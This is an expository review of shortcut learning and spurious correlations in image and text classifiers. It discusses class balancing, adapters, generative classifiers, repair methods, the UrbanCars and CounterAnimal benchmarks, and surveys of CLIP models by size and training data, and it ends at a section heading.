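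LaBonte and colleagues trained until the networks fitted the data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training when the classes were balanced by repetition or reweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. Non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1 in CelebA, so with repetition each blond man appears in training 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits to the few blond men. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

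Removal avoided the collapse on CelebA because it discards only dark-haired people. All 1,387 blond men remain, and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Removal did harm on Waterbirds because cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are the examples in the larger class where the shortcut fails.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the methods, removing examples from the larger class and then repeating examples from the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, after removal to a ratio of 2 to 1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3 to 1). On CelebA, removal alone was best, at 74.1%. The CivilComments figure comes from a version with four broad groups, so it isn't comparable with scores for the sixteen-group version. Choosing the ratio by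 worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices.

Balancing also changed the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 and 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted their training data perfectly and up to 40 among those that did not. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better on the worst group or did worse, with the largest declines under repetition and reweighting on CivilComments. An earlier study concluded that larger ResNets gain little in the worst group. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated it with balanced classes, the trend with size became much more favourable on Waterbirds, but on CelebA worst-group accuracy rose overall without a better trend.

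Even with balanced classes, the minority group's representations were more spread out along their main direction than the majority group's in almost every class. The class with the larger difference in spread usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. A wider spread could make a group harder to separate with one boundary, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test whether reducing the spread would help.

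### Adapters on frozen models

An adapter is a small network that transforms a frozen model's representation before classification, a middle option between training a new last layer and full fine-tuning. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) applied adapters to models such as CLIP. Ordinary adapter training did not reliably improve performance on the worst group, and sometimes made it worse than zero-shot performance. Zhang and Ré traced the problem to groups of the same class lying far apart in the representation. Ordinary training can separate most examples of the two classes without bringing those groups together.

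Their alternative adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together examples that share a label and pushes apart examples that don't. It concentrates on pairs the frozen model handles badly, and does not require group labels for the training data. On nine benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot use, although the adapters contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. This supports the view that large pretrained models often already represent the core feature, but it is a weaker test than training a new linear layer, because an adapter can combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot.

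### Generative classifiers

All these methods keep the usual training goal of predicting the label $y$ from the input $x$. A generative classifier learns the reverse, how likely each input is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The model adds random noise to a test picture many times, tries to remove it under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model on comments with a label token in front of each one. To classify a comment, the model computes how probable the comment's words are after each label.

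Generative classifiers should be less prone to gradient starvation, because they have to model the bird as well as the background. Li and colleagues measured the size of each example's gradient on CivilComments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients of majority examples soon vanished. In the generative one, gradients rose slightly over training and were similar for majority and minority examples.

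Every model was trained from random weights and tuned without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy and, in brackets, accuracy on data like the training data.

| Dataset | Standard training | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% (88.8%) | 31.6% (90.8%) | 79.4% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | 50.5% (92.4%) | 68.9% (94.1%) | 69.4% (91.2%) |
| CivilComments | 53.3% (90.6%) | 58.1% (90.1%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

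The generative classifiers had the best worst-group score on each dataset, but their lead was large only on Waterbirds. On CelebA they beat class balancing by half a point, and on CivilComments the lead came with a loss of more than ten points on ordinary data. Accuracy on ordinary data also rose on Waterbirds, so the gain there may be partly because the classifiers learn birds better from few pictures.

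Li and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Using larger ResNets as the ordinary classifiers did not close the gap on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, they trained the same language model to predict both the words and the label, with the label placed after the words. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, essentially the same as the 35.7% it reached when trained to predict only the label. Learning to model the text was therefore not enough unless the model also used that knowledge to classify.

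In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues compared linear versions of the two approaches on data with one core feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature varied little within a class (standard deviation 0.15), the generative method barely used the shortcut after 16 training examples, while the ordinary classifier needed thousands to reach that point. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one, both overall and on the minority group. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on the features that vary least within a class, which helps only when those are the core features.

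Diffusion models currently require too much computation to be practical classifiers, because they must process each picture many times for every possible label. No model was pretrained, so the results also don't show whether the generative approach adds anything to a strong pretrained representation. A pretrained ResNet-50 with a new last layer does better on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although it needs group labels.

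### When exceptions and group labels are scarce

Most of these benchmarks offer hundreds of minority examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods under conditions closer to a small medical study. In most of their datasets, each minority group had only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset and then tried to repair it.

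Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds a direction $v$ in the representation that encodes the shortcut and removes the variation along it, replacing a representation $a$ with

$$a - v v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the mean representation of examples without the shortcut feature. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters pictures until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks each altered picture, and if the correct label has not changed, the picture joins the training set with its original label.

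The table shows worst-group accuracy when every method that needed group labels had correct ones. In the first four rows, the shortcut matches the label 98% of the time.

| Task (shortcut) | Unrepaired | New last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
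| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicle maturity (follicle size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on the usual benchmarks, as one would expect if the representation lacked a usable core feature. But the test put it at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data and so refitted the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had already seen in training. In the follicle task, with 372 pictures, last-layer retraining had the highest score, although the test set had only about 150 pictures and the differences between methods were small.

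CFKD was the most consistent method overall, though on another version of the tissue task it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Unlike the other methods, it also had the help of a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender had helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Delzer and Bender then tried to get the group labels automatically by clustering heat maps that show which parts of a picture influenced the network. In four of nine dataset versions, the clusters were too poor to use. Tuning was unreliable even with correct labels, because each minority group had only two validation pictures, so its score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

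The methods differ considerably in the labels they need:

| Method | Group labels for training data | Group labels for held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For every example | For tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | None | For fitting the new layer and for tuning |
| *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to a first model's errors | None | For tuning |
| Class balancing | None | Optional, for tuning |
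| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | For a representative subset | For tuning |
| CFKD | None, but needs a teacher | None |
| Generative classifiers | None | None |

### Curing one shortcut and strengthening another

Group labels usually describe a single suspected shortcut, but a picture may contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens to the shortcuts that the labels leave out. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture shows a car on an urban or rural background, next to an object typical of one setting, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

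Suppose a developer knows about the backgrounds and defines four groups by car type and background. Within every group, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so a model that used the object and ignored the car would score 95% in all four. Group DRO would therefore do little to discourage reliance on the object, and a new last layer fitted to a set balanced only for background could rely on it just as heavily.

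In the experiments, methods given labels for one of the two shortcuts made the model rely less on that shortcut and more on the other. Methods that inferred the groups from a first model's errors had similar problems, and so did altering the backgrounds during training.

The researchers found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to ordinary test pictures, accuracy fell for nearly every model they tried, including large pretrained ones, and the models answered "carton" more often. Again, some training methods that made models rely less on one shortcut, such as texture, made them rely more on another, such as the watermark.

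Their own remedy trains several last layers on one shared representation, each using pictures altered to break a different shortcut. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. This method reduced reliance on several shortcuts without the trade-off, but it works only for shortcuts already identified.

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite for invisible traces, since correcting for compression also weakened the other traces. These traces are all fine pixel-level detail, so a network may detect them with some of the same features. A cow and a rural background look very different, and a network can lose the features for one while keeping those for the other.

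The training goals also differed. On UrbanCars, the model still had to predict the car type, and it could easily use the object to do so after the background had stopped helping. The compression correction changed the representation without using object labels, so the training didn't reward finding a substitute. This can't be the whole explanation, because stronger augmentations also reduced several traces together while the network was learning to classify objects.

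The two studies also measured different things. Stojnić and colleagues tested for other processing and camera traces, which are closely related to compression. They did not test for backgrounds or neighbouring objects, so their correction could have increased reliance on these without affecting the distraction scores. Many corrected models did better on sketches and artworks, though, which gives some reason to doubt that it did.

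## Surveys of released models by group

Many developers download a released model, often the one with the best ImageNet score, and use it unchanged. To find out whether a model chosen this way is also accurate on the worst group, researchers can score many released models on data with known groups and relate worst-group accuracy to model size, training data and architecture.

A survey of released models covers far more models than most laboratories could train, but the models' designs were not randomly assigned. Teams that build very large networks usually also use more data, higher-resolution images and newer training recipes, so a link between size and worst-group accuracy could come from any of these differences.

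### 194 caption-matching models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 caption-matching models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, from the public OpenCLIP collection. The models belong to 16 families and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training sets hold 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned pictures each.

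Every test was zero-shot. The model turns a picture $x$ into a representation $\phi_I(x)$, turns a description $t_c$ of each class into a representation $\phi_T(t_c)$, and picks the class whose description is most similar to the picture:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \; \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big),$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. There is no training set for the task, so if a model relies on backgrounds, the cause must lie in its pretraining or in the wording of the descriptions.

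The three tests were ImageNet (average accuracy over 1,000 classes), CelebA (worst-group accuracy on hair colour, with gender as the possible shortcut) and UrbanCars (worst-group accuracy on pasted-together pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead). To relate the scores to the models' designs, Sarridis and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on size, say, and its rank on accuracy, and no two models tie, then for $n$ models

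$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

(Many image models cut a picture into square patches before processing it, so more patches mean finer detail.)

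Model size predicts ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is not much better, with a correlation of 0.68 with the CelebA score but only 0.27 with the UrbanCars score. For example, a SigLIP model and a larger CLIP model scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 55 points apart, at 86.4% and 31.2%.

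Sarridis and colleagues also broke down the UrbanCars results by whether the background and the object matched the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. The corresponding correlations for training set size stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. The researchers suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right. That may be so, but all four correlations for model size are positive, so it is safer to conclude that larger models still tended to do slightly better when both cues were misleading, and that size helped much less there.

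### Models that differ only in size

The correlations are across models that differ in many ways at once. Sarridis and colleagues therefore selected 11 sets of models with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size, so that only the size of the image network varied. Across 26 pairs from these sets, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and did better in 25 pairs. On CelebA it scored an average of 0.6 points lower, doing better in 10 pairs and worse in 16. On UrbanCars it scored an average of 4.2 points lower, doing better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one.

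On CelebA the correlation was clearly positive, but the matched comparisons show no such pattern. Part of the reason must be that larger models usually came with better data. Another part is that the matched models had little room to improve, since all had at least a billion training images and nearly all already scored between 79% and 88% on the worst group, whereas the full collection includes much weaker models.

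The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is poor evidence that increasing model size hurts performance. The 26 comparisons include every possible pair within each set, so a set with four sizes contributes six overlapping pairs. Individual comparisons range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. Even if all 26 were independent, the average would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the loss would be indistinguishable from zero.

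The losses also come mostly from one line of models. In the nine comparisons involving SigLIP or its successor SigLIP 2, both trained on Google's WebLI dataset, the larger model lost 14.9 points on average. In the other 17, it gained an average of 1.5 points. The survey doesn't show why the larger SigLIP models do worse on UrbanCars. For the remaining families, the matched comparisons suggest that size makes little consistent difference.

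### Training data and fine detail

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than model size. The correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars supports this, but it depends heavily on the smallest datasets. Across the 19 datasets for which they give averages, the rank correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars score is about 0.63. Without the three datasets that have fewer than 150 million pictures, it drops to about 0.38. Models trained on the smallest dataset, which has 13 million pictures, get only 3.8% of ImageNet right, so their failure on UrbanCars may have little to do with shortcuts.

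A comparison within one architecture is more informative. These are the UrbanCars worst-group scores of base-size CLIP models:

| Training data | Captioned pictures | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 400 million | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 1 billion | 61.2% | 70.4% |
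| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 70.8% | 69.2% |

With coarse patches, models trained on the three larger datasets score 23 points higher on average than models trained on the three smaller ones. With fine patches, the advantage is under 4 points, and the best score comes from a model trained on one of the smaller datasets. More data may compensate for coarse patches, or the pattern may be due to chance, since there are only six datasets.

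The evidence for curation, the selection of good picture-caption pairs, is weaker than the largest gap suggests. On UrbanCars, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, and models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different models. Models trained on CommonPool-1B and those trained on its filtered counterpart, DataComp-1B, both averaged 62.0%, although the latter did far better on ImageNet and CelebA. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B averaged 49.7%, lower than those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B.

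Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven matched sets of architectures, and found that curated and larger datasets tended to do better. For many models, though, the effect of the dataset cannot be separated from that of the model family. The PE family and the dataset MetaCLIP-5.4B have identical figures on all three tests, evidently because the figures describe the same five models.

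There is somewhat better evidence that finer detail helps. In seven matched comparisons on UrbanCars, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered the score by 6.8 points, with drops in six of the seven. Raising the resolution added 3.4 points on average over 25 comparisons, but scores fell at several of the steps. On CelebA neither change had a clear effect, perhaps because a face already fills the picture.

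### Zero-shot gaps in pictures and text

*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study that covered fewer models but included language models. It tested CLIP on images, and Llama-2 and Pythia on text. The researchers asked each model for the label, then for the label with an instruction to ignore the suspected shortcut, and then for the suspected shortcut itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In their version of CelebA, the label is gender and the possible shortcut is hair colour, the reverse of the usual task.

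| The model predicts | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.4% (92.0%) | 77.7% (81.1%) | 59.3% (85.8%) | 76.5% (84.8%) |
| Label, told to ignore the shortcut | 61.4% (92.6%) | 86.7% (90.3%) | 52.8% (87.4%) | 78.0% (80.6%) |
| Suspected shortcut | 90.6% (96.3%) | 95.0% (99.2%) | 86.7% (92.7%) | 92.4% (96.2%) |

The gaps in the first row resemble those of networks trained on each dataset in the standard way. Setlur and colleagues conclude that using a model zero-shot, or few-shot with a handful of labelled examples, is no more robust to spurious correlations than standard training. A zero-shot model was never trained on the Waterbirds training set, so they infer that its pretraining data contained similar correlations.

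Telling the model to ignore the shortcut clearly helped on CelebA, hurt on CivilComments and changed little elsewhere. This is unsurprising for CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures, not to follow instructions.

All the models were good at identifying the shortcut feature, such as the background, which suggested a repair. Setlur and colleagues used the model to label that feature in a training set that already had class labels, formed groups from its answers, and trained a classifier on the frozen representation to do well on the worst group. On five tasks this nearly matched group DRO with human group labels, although someone still has to know which shortcut to ask about.

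The models tested also varied in scale, with CLIP models of three sizes, Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and different amounts of pretraining data. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy did not shrink with scale and sometimes widened, although it did shrink when the task was to predict the shortcut feature itself.

This result on data size seems to contradict Sarridis and colleagues. Some of the conflict may come from the measure, since Setlur and colleagues plot the gap, which can stay the same while both accuracies rise. But they also say that worst-group accuracy did not improve, so the two surveys probably do disagree, though they used different tasks and very different numbers of models.

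### How the wording of a prompt can look like a shortcut

An unlucky choice of words in the prompt can make a zero-shot classifier lean towards one class on every image, because nobody has adjusted the balance between the classes. Trained classifiers mostly don't have this problem.

Rewording the class descriptions can lower a model's worst-group accuracy even if the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model ignores the backgrounds and other objects in UrbanCars pictures. Its score for "country car" minus its score for "city car" is normally distributed, with a mean of +1 for country cars and −1 for city cars and a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The model gets 84% right in all eight groups. If new descriptions move this difference by 1 towards "city" for every picture, accuracy rises to 98% on city cars and falls to 50% on country cars, so worst-group accuracy drops by 34 points.

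A similar effect probably influences the survey. Models trained on 13 million images averaged 21.2% in their worst group on UrbanCars, where random guessing would get 50%. A model that has learned almost nothing can score that low only by favouring one answer, because of either the background or the wording. When resolution increased from 224 to 378 pixels, the score of MetaCLIP 2's H model rose from 46.1% to 76.8%, while that of the larger bigG fell from 52.0% to 31.2%. It is unclear why sharper images would make one model rely on backgrounds much less and the other much more.

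Worst-group accuracy combines the effects of a bias towards one label and reliance on a shortcut, but comparing groups that share a label separates them. A bias towards "city" lowers accuracy on country cars equally on both backgrounds, while reliance on the background lowers it only on city backgrounds.

Sarridis and colleagues described the cars as "compact", "sedan", "pickup" and so on, because "urban" and "country" would also have described the backgrounds. Zero-shot tests on Waterbirds often don't avoid this overlap, since the usual class names contain the words "water" and "land". Some of the 32-point gap that Setlur and colleagues measured on Waterbirds may come from these names.

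When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their tests with 80 prompt templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.19 would be unlikely to arise by chance among 194 independent models. These models aren't independent, since 85 of them belong to one family, but the result still suggests a weak relation between size and score. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same, and the correlation between data size and UrbanCars score was 0.49.

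UrbanCars pastes cars and cows onto scenes from other photographs, so a model may make errors because of the pasting as well as the misleading cue. CounterAnimal avoids this problem by using unedited animal photographs, sorted by background.

### The minimum of noisy scores

The downward bias of worst-group accuracy, which grows with the number of groups, can be estimated. If the true accuracy is $p$ in each of $k$ groups with $n$ test examples each, then roughly

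$$E[\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}] \approx p - c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_k$ depends only on the number of groups and is 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. With a true accuracy of 80% and 50 examples per group, the expected minimum is about 74% for four groups, as in CelebA, and 72% for eight, as in UrbanCars.

The bias in measured worst-group accuracy varies between models and can reverse their ranking. For example, two models might be tested on four groups of 50 examples. The first has a true accuracy of 80% in every group, but its lowest group score will be about 74% because of sampling noise. The second has a true accuracy of 95% in three groups and 75% in the fourth. The fourth group will almost always score lowest, so choosing the lowest score adds little bias, and the model will score about 75%. The second model scores higher, although its true worst-group accuracy is 5 points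 lower.

Sampling noise matters less in the survey. Nearly all the individual UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests about 250 test pictures per group. With that many pictures, the downward bias is at most about 4 points, and the random error of one group's score is about 3 points. The scores of the CLIP family alone have a standard deviation of 18 points. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why model size stops predicting the score or why two models differ by 55 points.

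### Recognising objects by their overall shape

In a study published in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs on pictures that kept only some of an object's visual features. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept its details but destroyed its overall shape.

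None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. Wherever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, they did worse than people.

This agrees with older work on single networks. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet, on 40 object silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's top answer matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its possible answers. It did relatively better on manufactured objects than on animals.

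The study by Kato, He and colleagues shows that networks are worse than people at using shape when it is the only cue. This alone doesn't establish that the networks rely on a shortcut, because fur is real evidence of a cat, and a network that needs it may never have had to learn from outlines. Black silhouettes are also unusual pictures for many networks, so the study doesn't show how much they would use shape in an ordinary photograph.

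Experiments that remove one feature at a time suggest that "texture instead of shape" is too simple a description of what these models use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) blurred the texture in photographs while keeping the edges, and a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original performance. It kept 83% when the photographs were cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. Shuffling a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, reduced performance the most. People showed a similar pattern, but disrupting local shapes affected them less. These results contradict a strong reliance on texture but are consistent with the silhouette results, since a network that recognises ears and wheels would not need the overall outline.

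Results also depend on the test pictures. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* also found networks substantially more dependent on texture than people are, but less so when the pictures included shading and shadows along with the outline. A bare silhouette may understate what a network can do with shape. The commercial systems in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) had no difficulty recognising the outline of a banana or the silhouette of a bear. This shows that some released models can recognise an object without surface detail, although two easy pictures don't establish human-level performance across 48 categories.

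Researchers disagree about whether more data could close the gap. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks biases them towards texture, and that neither more data nor augmentation will fix this. But Geirhos and other researchers got a ResNet-50 to classify mostly by shape without changing its architecture, by training the whole network on pictures with scrambled textures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also made networks rely on shape by changing their training, with at most 1.5 million pictures. So the type of data can matter a great deal even when the amount is small. Still, a network that favours shape when shape and texture conflict may not use the whole outline, and Kayyam could be right on that narrower point.

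### The dispute over scale

There is good evidence that larger models have representations better suited to avoiding shortcuts, but the claim that scale cures shortcuts confuses what a representation contains with what a released model does with it. When Setlur and colleagues trained group-robust classifiers on frozen CLIP representations, both average and worst-group accuracy rose with scale. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' survey of retrained last layers and with LaBonte and colleagues' finding that larger models generally did better on the worst group after suitably balanced fine-tuning. A developer who knows the shortcut can therefore generally train a more robust classifier from a larger model.

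For models used as released, the case that scale helps is much weaker. Sarridis and colleagues found little or no relation between model size and the UrbanCars score, and Setlur and colleagues found gaps that scaling did not close. Setlur and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, using a simplified version of caption matching and assuming that the correlation also holds in the pretraining pairs. The image features then combine the bird and the water but give the water more weight, and the descriptions "waterbird" and "water" get almost the same representation. The paper proves that even with unlimited pretraining data, such a model does worse than chance on examples that break the correlation.

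The proof assumes that adding data leaves the share of exceptions unchanged. For example, a web crawl ten times as large would contain ten times as many ducks on ponds and ten times as many ducks on lawns. The proof doesn't cover added data in which exceptions are more common. This would make a dataset's composition more important than its size. Sarridis and colleagues conclude roughly the same, although their comparisons of curated and unfiltered data don't yet establish it.

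The survey stops at 3.6 billion parameters and the language models at 13 billion, so these results don't settle what happens in the largest commercial systems, which are far larger and go through much more training after pretraining. Within the range the surveys cover, neither size nor release date reliably predicts worst-group accuracy. The SigLIP model that scored 86.4% in its worst group on UrbanCars has a close counterpart in SigLIP 2, with the same type of image network and the same resolution. The newer model scores 84.2% on ImageNet, a point higher than the older one, but only 48.8% in its worst group on UrbanCars.

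## Counterexamples in images

A counterexample is a test item on which the suspected shortcut feature points to the wrong answer. UrbanCars includes counterexamples such as a city car pasted into a field next to a cow, but models may also misclassify these pictures because of the cutting and pasting. Researchers have therefore looked for natural photographs in which the usual setting is absent, altered a single cue in existing photographs, and used image generators to produce the same scene with and without the cue. More control over the picture makes it easier to isolate the cue, but editing or generating the picture can itself cause errors.

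### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset from unedited photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The final dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

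The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30.2 percentage points lower on hard backgrounds than on easy ones.

That drop is inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs to lower this model's accuracy. Models of the same design trained on three other datasets lost 22 to 24 points, so selection probably explains some of the difference. Most of the drop still appeared in those models, perhaps because models tend to have trouble with the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the photographs in each class by how strongly they showed the usual cues, then measured the gap in accuracy between photographs with strong and weak cues. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

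Networks trained on ImageNet labels mostly lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they rely less on these backgrounds. But the ImageNet networks were also often better at recognising the animals, and their advantage is smaller over CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. VGG-11, an old ImageNet network, scored 73.4% on the easy photographs and 56.1% on the hard ones. Three CLIP models that scored 73% on the easy photographs scored between 52.2% and 56.6% on the hard ones.

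The same caution applies to model size. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrank from 20.0 points for a base-size model to 10.6 for the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and report that this also holds on a measure that adjusts for overall accuracy. But the adjusted difference looks modest. The odds of a right answer were 2.4 times as high on easy photographs as on hard ones for the base-size model, and 2.1 times as high for the largest.

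Photographs taken on snow and on grass can also differ in distance, light and the animal's pose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and placed them on plain grey to test how much of the gap between easy and hard photographs comes from the background. For one large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For two others, it stayed at about 10 and 6 points. The hard photographs must therefore be harder for reasons besides their backgrounds.

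Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach a stronger conclusion with a different method. To map the regions that support a model's answer, they group similar patches of a picture, block the model's access to one group at a time, and measure how much the answer's score falls. By this measure, the background accounted for only 6.2% of a CLIP model's errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

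But this method can miss background effects. Suppose snow raises the score for "polar bear". A polar bear on grass loses that support, so "brown bear" may score slightly higher. The map for "brown bear" would still centre on the animal, so the method would not attribute the error to the background, even though the model would have recognised the bear on snow. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the effect more directly with grey backgrounds, and their results suggest that the background matters a good deal for some models and very little for others.

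### What a matched pair needs

An editor can replace the snow behind a bear with grass without changing the bear, whereas nobody can photograph the same bear in the same pose on both. The two pictures isolate the background as a cue if the right answer is the same for both and nothing else has changed.

It also needs a control edit, a change of similar size that does not point to the wrong answer. Any edit can make a picture more cluttered or less natural. The effect of the cue is therefore

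$$\text{effect of the cue} = \text{Acc}_{\text{control edit}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{cue edit}}.$$

Suppose a model identifies the weather correctly in 90% of sunny street scenes. Its accuracy falls to 60% when the images are edited to give somebody an umbrella, and to 80% when a suitcase is added instead. Of the 30 points lost with the umbrella, 10 are probably due to clutter and 20 to the association between umbrellas and rain.

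Existing experiments meet these requirements to different degrees. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to the region of each picture containing the suspected shortcut. CLIP's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 30.8% in one case and from 67.7% to zero in another. The noise left the object untouched, so the correct answer cannot have changed. But noise in any one region may lower accuracy by making the whole picture unusual, and measuring that effect would require adding equal noise to an irrelevant region. Adding a watermark, as in the ImageNet carton experiment, needs a similar control, such as an unrelated mark of the same size.

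Agarwal and colleagues replaced the whole background in 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, using an image-editing model to put each object into 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals, and the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. They also changed the size, viewpoint and position of the objects, which helps separate the effect of the background from other causes of error. Still, the editing model may have altered the objects or left visible flaws. A closer control would use the same editing model to redraw each object in its usual setting.

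### How SpuriVerse works

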